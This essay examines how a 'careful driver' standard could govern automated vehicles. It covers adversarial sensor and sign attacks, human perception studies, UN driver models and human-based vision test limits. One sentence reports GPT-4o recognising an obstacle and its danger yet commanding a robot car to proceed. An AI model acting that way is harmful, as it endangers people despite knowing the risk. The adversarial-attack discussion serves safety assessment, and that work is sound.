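Attackers usually want to avoid attention, so several studies have asked people whether they can spot an alteration. *IAP* (2025) showed pairs of original and altered digital images to 28 people with a background in machine learning. They identified the altered image 94.5% of the time when it contained an older type of patch and 4.2% of the time when it contained a new one.

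*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) came closer to driving conditions by showing participants videos and asking whether they noticed anything abnormal that would make them take control of the car. More than 75% found one crude kind of digital patch conspicuous, while fainter patches were nearly imperceptible. For a patch on a physical object, 80% said they would have taken over. That is reassuring for a car with an attentive driver, but in an automated vehicle with nobody at the wheel, no one could take over.

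A driver may notice tampering and still read the sign correctly, or notice nothing and accept a forged plate, so these results are weak evidence about the human-equivalence standard. Of the questions asked in the DiffSign studies, only the one about a real sign bears directly on the standard. Ma and colleagues also asked whether each picture was likely to appear in daily life, and 41% thought so for DiffSign, but this question measures how suspicious a picture looks.

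Some drivers will notice something odd and slow down without working out what it is. If a driver reads the stickered sign correctly but brakes a little early, the stickers have changed her driving without making her believe anything false. Counting her as fooled would excuse almost any error by the machine.

The painted wall is harder to classify. A driver might think that the road ahead looks wrong, brake, and discover the wall only after stopping. She was mistaken about what was ahead of her, but right that she could not safely continue at the same speed. A machine's crash into the wall is therefore excusable if the standard is based on how she would describe the scene, but not if it is based on her judgement of whether she can safely continue. Her judgement suits a driving standard better, because it requires only what she needs to avoid the crash.

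The standard would also give a vehicle credit for slowing when it cannot identify a sign, since that is roughly what the suspicious driver did. Guo and colleagues point out that if a network's outputs keep changing from frame to frame, the vehicle may detect a malfunction and stop safely.

An attacker may also want an automated vehicle to react cautiously. A careful driver who sees a strange poster may ease off the accelerator for a moment, but she would not brake to 5 km/h on a fast road. An assessor would have to compare how much the driver and the vehicle slow down, not just whether they do.

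### Two readings for unseen attacks

The standard can support opposite conclusions about an attack that no driver can perceive. Suppose someone shines an infrared pattern on a stop sign and an automated vehicle drives past without stopping.

On the strict reading, the vehicle breaches the standard. The pattern has not changed the driver's judgement, so D(x′) = D(x), and the machine's output must not change either. The vehicle also fails the condition that uses the truth, T, because the driver correctly sees a stop sign. To comply, the vehicle would have to resist every infrared pattern, flicker rate and kind of radio interference, at any strength and from any direction.

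No finite test can show that a vehicle's error rate is zero. If a vehicle handles n randomly chosen attacks without an error, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate on such attacks is below about 3/n, or 0.1% after 3,000 attacks. An attacker would not choose at random, so the real risk could be much higher.

On the permissive reading, the standard does not cover the attack. People cannot see infrared light, so there is no human performance to match. A manufacturer might add that it makes little sense to ask how well a careful driver would interpret a false lidar pulse.

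The choice depends on the wording of the standard, as the infrared pattern and the erased car show:

| Wording | Infrared pattern on a stop sign | Car erased from the lidar data |
|---|---|---|
| The machine may fail only where a careful driver would fail. | Breach. The driver sees the stop sign. | Breach. The driver sees the car. |
| The machine must not misjudge information that the driver also receives and judges correctly. | No rule about the infrared light, but the visible sign still counts. | No rule about the laser pulses, but any camera images still count. |
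| The machine may fail only if a careful driver, shown the sensor's output, would fail too. | Probably a breach, because much of the sign remains legible. | No breach, because the car is missing from the data. |

People usually use the first wording to state the human-equivalence standard, and it leads to the strict reading. The second supports the permissive reading, but a vehicle with cameras as well as lidar still receives the light from the car ahead, as a driver does. It would have an excuse only if the attack had spoiled all the information that both the vehicle and a driver receive. The third wording would be the easiest to test, since researchers could show people the recorded images, but it would excuse a vehicle for driving into a car in plain view.

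The strict reading is better for road users. A pedestrian at the junction sees an ordinary stop sign and expects traffic to obey it. The manufacturer also chose the sensors. If it left out the infrared filter to improve night vision, it is reasonable to expect it to deal with the resulting weakness.

Good design can sometimes protect against a whole class of attack, which testing cannot do. An infrared filter blocks the light before it reaches the network, whatever its pattern. A sensor that exposes the whole image at once does not produce the stripes that Guo and colleagues exploited. An engineer can explain why each measure works, and a tester can check that the filter or sensor performs as designed.

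These defences have drawbacks. A filter removes the improvement in night vision. As an alternative, Sato and colleagues tried software that looks for the grainy texture of laser light. At night it caught 92% of their infrared attacks but also flagged 6.7% of untouched signs. Some lidars have a different protection, which checks for a pattern in the timing of their own pulses. A more complex pattern would be harder to imitate, but it would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

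### Comparing what the vehicle does

A regulator could compare the vehicle's driving with a careful driver's, which avoids the question of how a person would perceive infrared light. A careful driver would have stopped at the sign, and the vehicle did not.

This comparison removes the puzzle about perception but keeps most of the strict reading. The infrared pattern does not affect the driver's behaviour, so any attack that makes the vehicle behave worse still counts against the vehicle. Testers still cannot try every pattern, but they can disregard errors that other parts of the vehicle correct.

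Many attacks that fool a vehicle's sensors or detectors may not change how it drives. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) shows that erasing an object from lidar data leads to a collision only if the vehicle relies mainly on lidar when it combines its sensor data, and if the attack continues for long enough and close enough to the object. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, the DiffSign attack made the car stop in all ten runs. An older pattern never did, even though it could fool a detector at close range, because the detector picked up the sign too late to affect the driving.

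There is little published evidence on outcomes. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that most attack studies leave out a vehicle's existing safety mechanisms. The paper tests emergency braking and driver intervention, but only in simulation and with fixed rules for how the driver reacts. The collisions in the road patch experiment show that emergency braking does not always prevent a crash.

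Comparing the vehicle's driving with a careful human's also covers errors that a rule about perception would miss. GPT-4o correctly identified the obstacle and the danger but still commanded the robot car to proceed.

The outcome measured should be what the vehicle did, not whether anyone was hurt. A vehicle that runs a stop sign at an empty junction has failed to act as a careful driver would, even though it harms no one.

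### Attacks on human eyes

Manufacturers can reply that human drivers have weaknesses too. A laser pointer or a badly aimed headlight can dazzle a driver without disturbing a radar. If automated vehicles have to resist signals that do not affect people, it seems unfair to ignore the signals that affect only people.

Dazzle differs from most of the attacks above because the victim notices it. A careful driver who cannot see slows down. The closest equivalent for a machine is a light that blinds its camera, and the vehicle can slow down too. The infrared pattern on a stop sign gives no such warning. Forged signs are a better example of a human weakness, but they usually also mislead machines, and the standard already excuses those errors.

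An attack can also be invisible and still harm people. In the lidar experiments, anyone whom the laser might reach wore protective goggles.

The complaint about fairness is valid but limited. The human-equivalence standard counts every error that only the machine makes, without crediting the machine for avoiding errors that only people make. Under a comparison of overall safety, such as the one in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle's resistance to dazzle could offset its weakness to infrared light.

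## How approval tests represent a careful driver

To compare a vehicle's driving with a careful driver's, a regulator needs to know what the careful driver would have done. UN Regulation No. 157 contains two reference driver models, which are sets of equations that represent a careful driver's reactions in a simulated test. British and Dutch officials are instead adapting the methods of driving examiners.

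Regulation No. 157, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways. Annex 3 deals with three emergencies: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. Assessors simulate each emergency at many speeds and distances, using a model of a careful driver. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, assessors can class it as preventable, and the automated system has to avoid it too. Otherwise, they can class it as unpreventable. According to the annex, automated systems may well prevent some of these "unpreventable" collisions, but they aren't required to.

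### A driver with fixed reaction times

Japan proposed the first model. When another car cuts in, the simulated driver reacts in four steps:

1. As long as the other car stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane, the driver treats its movement as normal wandering and does nothing.
2. Once it strays further, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
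4. If the cars are then less than two seconds from colliding at their present speeds, the driver brakes, reaching 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds. Otherwise the driver waits.

A car at 60 km/h covers 16.7 metres a second, so before braking starts it travels:

**16.7 × (0.4 + 0.75) ≈ 19 metres**

It would need about 23 metres more to stop completely. The driver never steers.

In November 2020, Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre criticised the Japanese draft in *Safety assurance of automated driving systems. Raising the level of ambition*. They objected that nobody had properly validated the model and that it would be hard to extend to other situations, and they doubted that it represented attentive drivers well. They also objected that it ignored the extra safety that modern technology could provide, which is a version of the argument that a human standard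 is too low.

Ciuffo and colleagues compared the Japanese driver model with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the company Mobileye for keeping a safe distance. In simulated cut-ins at 60 km/h, a car following Mobileye's rules avoided considerably more collisions than the Japanese model. In a few cases, though, the car following the rules braked and was hit, while the Japanese model did not brake and got past before the other car finished moving across. Ciuffo and colleagues therefore suggested calling a collision unpreventable only if both approaches led to a crash. They acknowledged that distance rules alone can't show whether automated vehicles are safer than human drivers.

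### A driver who anticipates

The second model came from the same research centre, and Mattas helped develop it. Its driver starts braking gently when a risk appears and brakes harder as the risk grows.

The driver first checks whether the other car is ahead, slower and moving towards the driver's lane. If so, there is a possible collision when:

**time for the other car to reach the driver's path < time for the driver to pass it completely + 0.1 seconds**

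The model then calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The cautious score rises from 0 when the gap becomes too short for the driver to stop comfortably if the other car brakes hard. The critical score rises from 0 when the gap becomes too short for comfortable braking to prevent a collision even if the other car keeps its speed. The braking, in m/s², is:

**cautious score × 4, if the critical score is 0**

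**4 + critical score × 2, if the critical score is above 0**

It begins 0.75 seconds after the driver identifies the risk and can reach 6 m/s², less than in the first model.

Suppose the driver is travelling at 60 km/h and a car doing 40 km/h is moving into the lane. The table shows how hard each model's driver would decide to brake at different gaps, assuming the first driver's 1.15 seconds have passed.

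| Gap | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | No braking | No braking |
| 35 m | No braking | 2.2 m/s² |
| 15 m | No braking | 4.0 m/s² |
| 7.5 m | 7.6 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
| 6 m | 7.6 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |

The second driver starts to respond at about 42 metres and the first at about 11. Both are supposed to be competent and careful.

### Near-crashes replayed with each model

*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) was the first study to check either model against real emergencies. It used 38 near-crashes from a US study that had recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. In each near-crash, a slower car cut in front of the volunteer, who braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements and replaced the volunteer's braking with each model's response.

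| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the real driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later but avoided a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, and did not crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

Without braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The volunteers prevented all 24 crashes, but the first model failed to prevent 3 of them.

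In all three, the other car was moving sideways quite fast. The first model allows the same 1.15 seconds however quickly the other car moves. If the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the cars 1.9 metres, a car that drifts across at 0.5 metres a second will be about 15 centimetres over the line when the driver is ready to brake. At 1.5 metres a second, it will be 1.3 metres over and already in the driver's path. The volunteers probably noticed the other car's speed as well as its position, since 63% of them braked while it was still entirely in its own lane. The first model did so in 35% of the events where it braked.

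The second model, by contrast, braked too early. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the volunteer did, and in one it braked for a car that was still two lanes away.

Either error could distort an approval. If the model brakes too late, assessors will wrongly excuse the automated system by calling some collisions unpreventable when ordinary drivers avoid them. If the model brakes too early, they may demand more of the system than a careful person could do. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly, straightens up, and then cuts in sharply a second or two later. A driver who braked at the first drift would avoid the collision, but a careful driver might reasonably have ignored it.

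The sample included only near-crashes, 38 in all, so the volunteers had necessarily avoided every crash and the first model could only match their record or do worse. The timing differences are therefore better evidence than the three crashes. The researchers also left out events in which the driver had steered or distraction had contributed, which favours the volunteers. However, 66% of the drivers were under 35, compared with 32% of licensed drivers in the United States, and younger drivers tend to recognise hazards more slowly. Nobody had selected the volunteers as careful and competent, so it still counts against the first model that it reacted later than they did.

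### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's NIEON model, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", represents a hypothetical driver who is never drunk, tired or looking elsewhere. Olleja and colleagues describe it as a model of surprise, in which the driver expects other road users to behave in certain ways and reacts after seeing enough to abandon that expectation.

This approach could solve the fixed-delay problem, because a car that swerves across gives stronger evidence than one that drifts, so the driver should change their mind sooner. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering it for future benchmarks but did not test it on their 38 events. The Department for Transport mentions an operator that compares its system with an ideal driver who never gets distracted or tired, and thinks such a driver may resemble a careful and competent one "under some definitions".

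Koopman argued that, in the collision near a Californian school, a careful driver would have slowed down before the child appeared. A model built on expectations could represent this caution if its driver expected children to run out near a school at drop-off time. If the driver expected an empty road, the model would only measure how fast an attentive person reacts to a surprise that a careful person might have foreseen.

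### Reacting to something already recognised

Neither model in Regulation No. 157 includes the possibility that the driver will misread a sign or fail to notice a car. The simulation supplies the other car's exact position and speed, and the equations determine when and how hard to brake. In the original 2021 text, reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria, the duty to avoid hitting a car that cut in depended partly on whether its sideways movement had been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Ciuffo and colleagues note that Mobileye's distance rules also leave out sensor failure.

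A more complete model would include m, the probability that the driver does not recognise the hazard in time, and c, the probability of a crash if the driver does recognise it. If a driver who misses the hazard always crashes, then:

**probability of a crash = m + (1 − m) × c**

The UN models set m, the probability that the driver misses the hazard, to zero. If a careful driver actually missed a certain hazard 2% of the time and crashed in 5% of the remaining cases, the true crash rate would be 6.9%, counting every miss as a crash, but the models would give 5%.

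This makes the models strict about failures of detection. If a vehicle crashes because it failed to detect a car, the crash counts as preventable if the simulated driver would have braked in time. A driver model would treat the painted wall, for example, as a stationary obstacle and class the collision as preventable, even if most careful people would have driven into it, because the model cannot identify cases in which a person would be fooled too.

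The tests' larger weakness is their choice of scenes. A simulated cut-in involves an ordinary car in plain view, and if the simulation also gives the automated system that car's exact position, it does not test the cameras or the neural network at all. A system could then pass every cut-in test and still read a 30 sign altered with tape as 80.

UNECE's text also requires physical tests, which manufacturers cannot replace with simulation. The usual targets are mass-produced vehicles, or soft dummies made to resemble a car or pedestrian to the system's sensors, so the tests show whether the system responds to a normal-looking object. The approval authority may also use targets that are harder for radar to detect, such as very small vehicles or ones with plastic bodywork, but these are not designed to mislead a camera.

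The regulation deals with missed detections mainly in Annex 4, which governs the audit of the manufacturer's safety documents. The annex lists false and missed detections among the hazards the manufacturer must consider, together with disturbances such as fog, shadows and sunlight. The manufacturer can cover cyber-attacks through its analysis under Regulation No. 155. The authority then makes spot checks.

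One requirement in Annex 4 comes close to a rule about deception. The manufacturer must show that its system does not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each "safety relevant" scenario. The scenario requirement would cover an altered sign or a misleading patch of road only if it were listed as such a scenario. The manufacturer would then have to compare the system with human driving in that scenario, and a good record elsewhere would not be enough. Because the comparison concerns risk, the manufacturer could still rely on a map or on slower driving to offset the system's error.

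### Driving examiners as a model

Behavioural assessment starts with a drive on a real road or track, where the vehicle has to perceive its surroundings for itself. In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests, and the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicle types, adapted driving examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Department for Transport expects the resulting behavioural competencies to support full authorisation as well as pilots.

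Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), officials review the safety case to judge whether a vehicle is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. They may also ask for a driving demonstration, and they assess protection against cyber threats separately. A company whose vehicle drives well in a demonstration could therefore still have to explain in writing how the vehicle handles altered signs, but only if a reviewer asks.

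In 2020 the Dutch publication Compact reported that the country's vehicle authority, RDW, was developing the idea of a driving licence for vehicles with partners including CBR, which runs Dutch driving tests. RDW is now considering a behavioural assessment for automated lane keeping, which would compare the vehicle's behaviour with several categories taken from standards for human driving. According to the Department for Transport, RDW defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to be admitted to CBR's training programme for examiners.

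This standard is more demanding than an ordinary licence. It also has a practical advantage over a set of equations, because a regulator can recruit people who meet it, put them on the same road as the vehicle and record what they do. Their responses could supply D, the careful driver's judgement, for scenes that no reference model covers. In Britain the results might need adjusting, because the draft safety principles call for representative data and would-be examiners may drive better than most law-abiding people.

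Examiners can also penalise excessive caution. RDW adviser Vroegop (2024) stresses in the presentation *Towards Autonomous Driving* that an automated vehicle's behaviour must be recognisable, understandable and predictable. A vehicle that braked for cars two lanes away, as the second UN model did, would be hard for the driver behind to understand.

In a driving test for people, an examiner who sees a candidate obey several ordinary 30 signs can safely assume that the candidate would also understand one with tape across it, because people with normal eyesight read signs in much the same way. But a neural network may read thousands of clean signs correctly and fail on the taped one, so an ordinary test drive would give the same false reassurance as a simulated cut-in.

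### Putting deceptive scenes into the test

Assessors could add such scenes without changing the basic method. Regulation No. 157 already directs authorities to check situations that are critical for detection, and gives "object difficult to detect" as an example. It also allows them to choose the test parameters and add tests within the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. For lane keeping, they might use a patch that resembles dirt on the road, or a poster that resembles a sign. A test for city driving could include a speed limit sign altered with tape, a bent stop sign and a stranger holding a "Proceed" placard. The assessors would have to use a closed track, since a misleading sign on a public road would endanger other road users.

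Drivers who met the Dutch standard would drive the course first. The vehicle would then have to read correctly every sign that nearly all of them had read correctly. The drivers would need to know as little as possible about the purpose of the course, because people who expect a trick are more likely to notice one.

Assessors cannot always tell what a driver saw by watching them drive. In slow traffic, for example, a driver may misread the speed limit without it affecting their speed. Having the driver describe what they see would help. In Britain, applicants for driving examiner jobs drive for about 45 minutes on various types of road and spend about five of those minutes talking through what they observe, how they rank the risks and what they plan to do (DVSA, *Driving Examiner Recruitment Assessment Drive*, 2025). The equivalent for an automated vehicle would be a log of the objects and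 signs it detected. An end-to-end system may not produce such a log, and assessors would then have to set up scenes where a misreading was bound to affect the driving.

The number of scenes limits what a test can show. If the vehicle is fooled with probability q in each scene, and the scenes are independent, its chance of getting through k of them without an error is:

**(1 − q)ᵏ**

| How often a scene fools the vehicle | Chance of passing 5 scenes | Chance of passing 20 scenes |
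|---|---|---|
| 9 times in 10 | about 0.001% | practically zero |
| 1 time in 2 | 3% | about 0.0001% |
| 1 time in 10 | 59% | 12% |
| 1 time in 100 | 95% | 82% |

Five scenes would be enough to identify a vehicle that such tricks nearly always fool, but they would reveal very little about one that is fooled 1 time in 100. Repeating one scene 20 times would be less informative than testing 20 different scenes, because the vehicle may make the same mistake, or avoid it, every time.

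Manufacturers could tune a vehicle to a fixed set of scenes, just as they could to a list of known attacks, so assessors would have to change the scenes between tests and keep the new ones secret. They would also need to include many ordinary signs and deduct points for needless braking, or a vehicle could pass by slowing down for everything.

An examiner's course would work best for visible deceptions that a vandal or prankster could make with tape, paint or a printed poster. Testing infrared light or false lidar pulses would require special equipment, and the human drivers' results would add nothing because the drivers would see an ordinary road. A course of practical length also could not include the thousands of small variations in an image that a machine might read differently from a careful driver.

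## Testing vision systems against measured human limits

An examiner's course has room for perhaps a few dozen scenes, while a computer can run many thousands of altered pictures through a vision network in an afternoon. To apply the human-equivalence standard to those pictures, testers need to know which ones people can still interpret. Hu and colleagues measured this in 2022 for one simple task, recognising cars in photographs. Their method is the most direct attempt to turn the standard into a test. They estimated how far a picture can degrade before people's answers measurably worsen, and called everything up to that point the human-tolerated range. A network passes if its answers stay reliable across that range.

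### Scoring a change by its effect on people

Testers could measure a change by the setting in the image-editing software, such as 40% more brightness. But the same setting can make a car easier to see in a dark photograph and wash it out in a bright one. Hu and colleagues therefore used two formulas from research on image quality. One estimates whether a person could see the change at all. The other, visual information fidelity (VIF), estimates how much of the original visual information survives. It gives 1 for a picture as good as the original, less for a worse picture and more for a better one. The visual-change score is:

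**0, if people cannot see the change or it improves the picture**

**1 − VIF, otherwise**

A score of 1 means the change has destroyed all the visual information. One brightened photograph of a car scored 0.507, and a heavily blurred one scored 0.985.

To choose changes that matter for safety, the researchers used a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision, from the light source to the camera. Of the 50 kinds of change in two standard software libraries, 45 could create a hazard, and the researchers tested eight of those.

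VIF suits changes such as noise, blur and poor light, but not changes in geometry, such as a sign someone has twisted on its pole.

### What people could still recognise

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a pattern of visual noise, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". For each kind of change, the researchers made 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged each picture. This produced 40,000 answers about altered pictures and 40,000 about originals.

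The researchers then sorted the altered pictures by visual-change score and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. They did this separately for accuracy and for the share of labels that stayed the same.

| Change | Limit for correct answers | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Random noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
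| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shifted red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Most of the measured human limits are high. People could still tell whether a picture contained a car after frost had removed more than four-fifths of its visual information. They would probably need a much clearer picture to tell a 30 from an 80 on a speed limit sign.

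The two limits for contrast are far apart because people's answers can change without becoming less accurate. Suppose people misjudge 5 of 100 original pictures, and a different 5 after the contrast changes. Their accuracy is 95% both times, but 10 labels have changed. Some of the changed labels may come from differences between people, because nobody saw both versions of the same picture.

The limits changed little when the researchers recalculated them from random subsets of 60% of the pictures, but they were different for another kind of picture. On the tiny photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection, the frost limit for correct answers was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A distant sign occupies only a small patch of a car camera's image, so a regulator might need separate limits for near and distant signs, and for different cameras.

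The number of participants also affects the limits. Suppose people recognise 95% of the original pictures. With 100 answers at a given level of frost, accuracy has to fall to 90% before the drop is statistically significant, but with 2,500 answers a fall to about 94.2% is enough. A small experiment can therefore make the human-tolerated range too wide, so the network is required to recognise pictures that people already find difficult.

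### The pass rule

Hu and colleagues set two requirements, which correspond to the correct-judgement and no-change versions of the standard. Within the human-tolerated range:

**Preserved correctness: accuracy on altered pictures ≥ accuracy on originals**

**Preserved predictions: share of labels kept ≥ share kept under the mildest changes**

The second requirement has the practical advantage that testers do not need to know the right answers.

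A network passes only if the test shows, with 95% confidence, that its performance has not dropped at all. The network ResNet50, for example, recognised cars with 99.53% accuracy in the original pictures and 99.08% in the noisy ones. The estimated drop was 0.0045, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The upper end of the one-sided confidence interval is:

**0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145**

The drop could plausibly be as large as 1.45 percentage points, so ResNet50 failed. None of the 13 networks met the requirements at 95% confidence.

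This result sounds worse than it is, because the rule leaves no margin. With the same standard deviation, ResNet50 would have had to do about one percentage point better on noisy pictures than on clean ones to pass. A network unaffected by noise would still fail about 19 times in 20. Several networks kept slightly more labels than required, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

The rule is also lenient in that it compares each network with its own performance on clean pictures rather than with human accuracy. A poor network that recognised 70% of cars in clean pictures and 72% in altered ones could pass in a large enough test, while ResNet50 fails despite recognising more than 99%. People's answers determine which pictures belong in the test, but not how many the network must get right. A pass would show that the network is stable where people are, but the human-equivalence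 standard requires more than that.

### From whole pictures to objects on a road

In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) added random noise to a photograph taken from a car and gave it to YOLOv4, a widely used object detector. The detector then misidentified a sign as a traffic light, but it also found a car that it had missed in the original. A strict rule that the output must not change counts both as failures, although the second is an improvement.

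In that early work, a formula decided that the noise was invisible, and no volunteers checked.

Driving requires more than a label for a whole picture. A detector must find each object and then say what it is. Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023), in *DecompoVision*, tested these two steps separately. They used precision, the share of a detector's reports that are right, and split it as follows:

**precision of detection = precision of locating × precision of classifying what was located**

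A network that meets the requirement for each step also meets the requirement for detection as a whole, but it can meet the overall requirement while failing one of the steps. Suppose fog lowers the precision of locating objects from 0.9 to 0.8 but raises the precision of classifying them from 0.8 to 0.9. Overall precision is the product of the two, so it stays at 0.72 even though locating has become less precise.

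Their results for detecting people include two detectors with the same overall score for average precision, 0.39. They differed in how far they met each requirement, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Detector | Locating people | Classifying what it located |
|---|---|---|
| R101-C4-3x | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| R101-DC5-3x | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Overall scores provide no basis for choosing between the two detectors, but an engineer worried about missed pedestrians might prefer the second, and one worried about false alarms might prefer the first.

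The human experiments behind this work covered only two changes, frost and brightness, according to the project's page *Human Experiment*. People take longer to draw boxes around objects than to say whether they saw a car, so extending the method to rain, glare and darkness would be expensive.

### Comparing networks with human accuracy

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared networks directly with people, which removed the main weakness of the 2022 rule. The study tested 7,718 participants and 21 networks on 14 kinds of distortion. Participants still had 200 milliseconds to view each image, but they now chose from 16 categories.

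For each kind of distortion, the researchers plotted accuracy against visual change, once for people and once for the network. Their main index is:

**1 − (area by which people lead the network) / (total area under the human curve)**

A network scores 1 if it is at least as accurate as people at every level of distortion. A lead at one level does not offset a weakness at another. Suppose people average 80% accuracy, and a network is 10 points worse than they are over half the range and 10 points better over the other half. The network has the same average accuracy as people, but it scores only 1 − 0.05/0.80 ≈ 0.94.

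No network matched human accuracy over the full range of distortion. The gap was largest for blur. With random noise, the three best networks were more accurate than people once the visual-change score passed 0.85, but a vehicle gets no credit for that under the human-equivalence standard.

Retraining a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 pictures raised its score from 0.569 to 0.770 for blur like that caused by rough glass, and from 0.521 to 0.690 for frost. This supports the 2022 paper's suggestion that networks fail partly because their training omits some of the changes that people tolerate.

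The experiment also found that four kinds of random noise affected people in much the same way, as did five kinds of blur. Testers could therefore save money by using one human experiment to set the limit for each group. The kinds of noise affected the networks differently, however, so testers would still have to try each one on the machine.

These results are from networks available in 2024, and some newer ones do better. In the 2025 tests of *LAION-C*, the best networks equalled or slightly surpassed people on most of the new distortions. Neither study shows whether a network meets the human-equivalence standard, because each compares average accuracy over many pictures. A network can match people's average and still get pictures wrong that people get right, as the research on error consistency shows.

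### How driving researchers set the limit

Researchers who test driving software also need to know when an image is too poor for a fair test, but they have mostly judged this by eye. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) tested 32 kinds of image change on two driver assistance tasks. They increased each change until they could no longer understand the scene, then set the maximum just below that point. Every category of change caused failures.

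*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) used three assessors, who worked independently and then agreed on a limit, set at the point where a person could no longer confidently tell from the picture how to drive. This question is much closer to the careful-driver standard than "car or not car", because a driver may be unable to name an object and still know to brake. But three assessors are too few to represent careful drivers. The software can also add moving effects, such as drops sliding down a lens. The strongest setting for these makes the effect fully visible, with no check on what people can see through it.

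Other recent work measures only the machine's limits. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a search for the mildest fog, rain, snow or glare at which each of four detectors fails. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) points out that testers cannot tell from separate limits for fog and rain which mixtures of the two are safe. The same is true of human limits. Hu's group measured frost and darkness one at a time, but drivers often meet them together.

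One could also list the conditions in which perception must work, without reference to human drivers. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) does this for vehicle cameras. It sorts the causes of poor images into five groups, such as ageing parts and the environment, and lists the possible combinations within each group. The groups have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations, so combining all five would give about 80 million situations. But malicious attack is a single true-or-false entry, so a tester could not tell from the list whether the attack was a strip of tape or a laser.

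Measured limits could still be useful in an approval. *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025), from Hu's group, extends an established method for writing safety arguments about machine learning to cover changes such as frost and dim light. A manufacturer could use the extended method to include human-based limits in its safety case.

### A fifth of a second and a driver's view

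Human vision researchers show images briefly because people who can look for longer have time to reconsider what they saw, which a simple image classifier cannot do. The short exposure makes the comparison fairer, but it is unlike driving. A driver who can see a sign for 3.6 seconds has 18 times as long as the participants did. The sign also looks larger as the car approaches, and the driver can use the street to judge the likely speed limit.

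If people had longer to look, they could probably cope with more fog or noise. The human limits would then be higher, and a vehicle would have to cope with more to meet them. In this respect, the published limits probably set too low a standard for machines.

Other features of the experiments have the opposite effect, and may make the published limits too high for a driver who is also watching a junction. Participants knew what to look for and had nothing else to do, and choosing between "car" and "not car" is much easier than noticing an unexpected cyclist. Nobody can tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

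The participants passed checks that they had understood the task, but nobody selected them for their driving. Experienced drivers are easy to recruit. *From Particles to Perils* (2026), a study of software that generates hazardous traffic, recruited 30 of them, all with valid licences, through the online service Prolific and showed them 12 driving videos. The study asked only how realistic the other vehicles' movements looked, but a regulator could ask the same kind of panel what the speed limit was or whether the road ahead was clear. The regulator would have to add a driving assessment to find out which drivers were careful.

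Current vision networks are poor substitutes for the volunteers, though using them would be cheaper. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (July 2026) compares more than 50 networks with measurements of the smallest colour differences people can see. The best network scored less than 0.25 on a measure of overlap where 1 would be a perfect match.

### How many trials a fair comparison needs

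A regulator with a suitable panel could replace the zero-margin rule with a non-inferiority test, which is a statistical test that one system is worse than another by no more than a stated margin. Suppose careful drivers miss 2% of hazards, and the regulator will accept a machine that misses up to one percentage point more. The regulator allows a 5% risk of passing a machine that is a full point worse, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as good as the drivers. The number of trials needed on each side is:

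**(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 2,425**

The first two numbers come from the 5% risk and the 80% chance. In a test of this size, the drivers would miss about 48 hazards, and the machine could miss up to about 56 and still pass.

A stricter margin soon makes the test impractical:

| Margin | Miss rate the machine must stay below | Trials on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4% | about 610 |
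| 1 point | 3% | about 2,425 |
| 0.5 points | 2.5% | about 9,700 |
| 0.1 points | 2.1% | about 242,000 |

One point sounds small, but it allows the machine half as many misses again as the drivers.

A one-point margin would have changed one of ResNet50's results. In the noise test, the upper bound for lost labels was 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 ≈ 0.0085, which is within that margin, but the upper bound for lost accuracy was 0.0145, which exceeds it.

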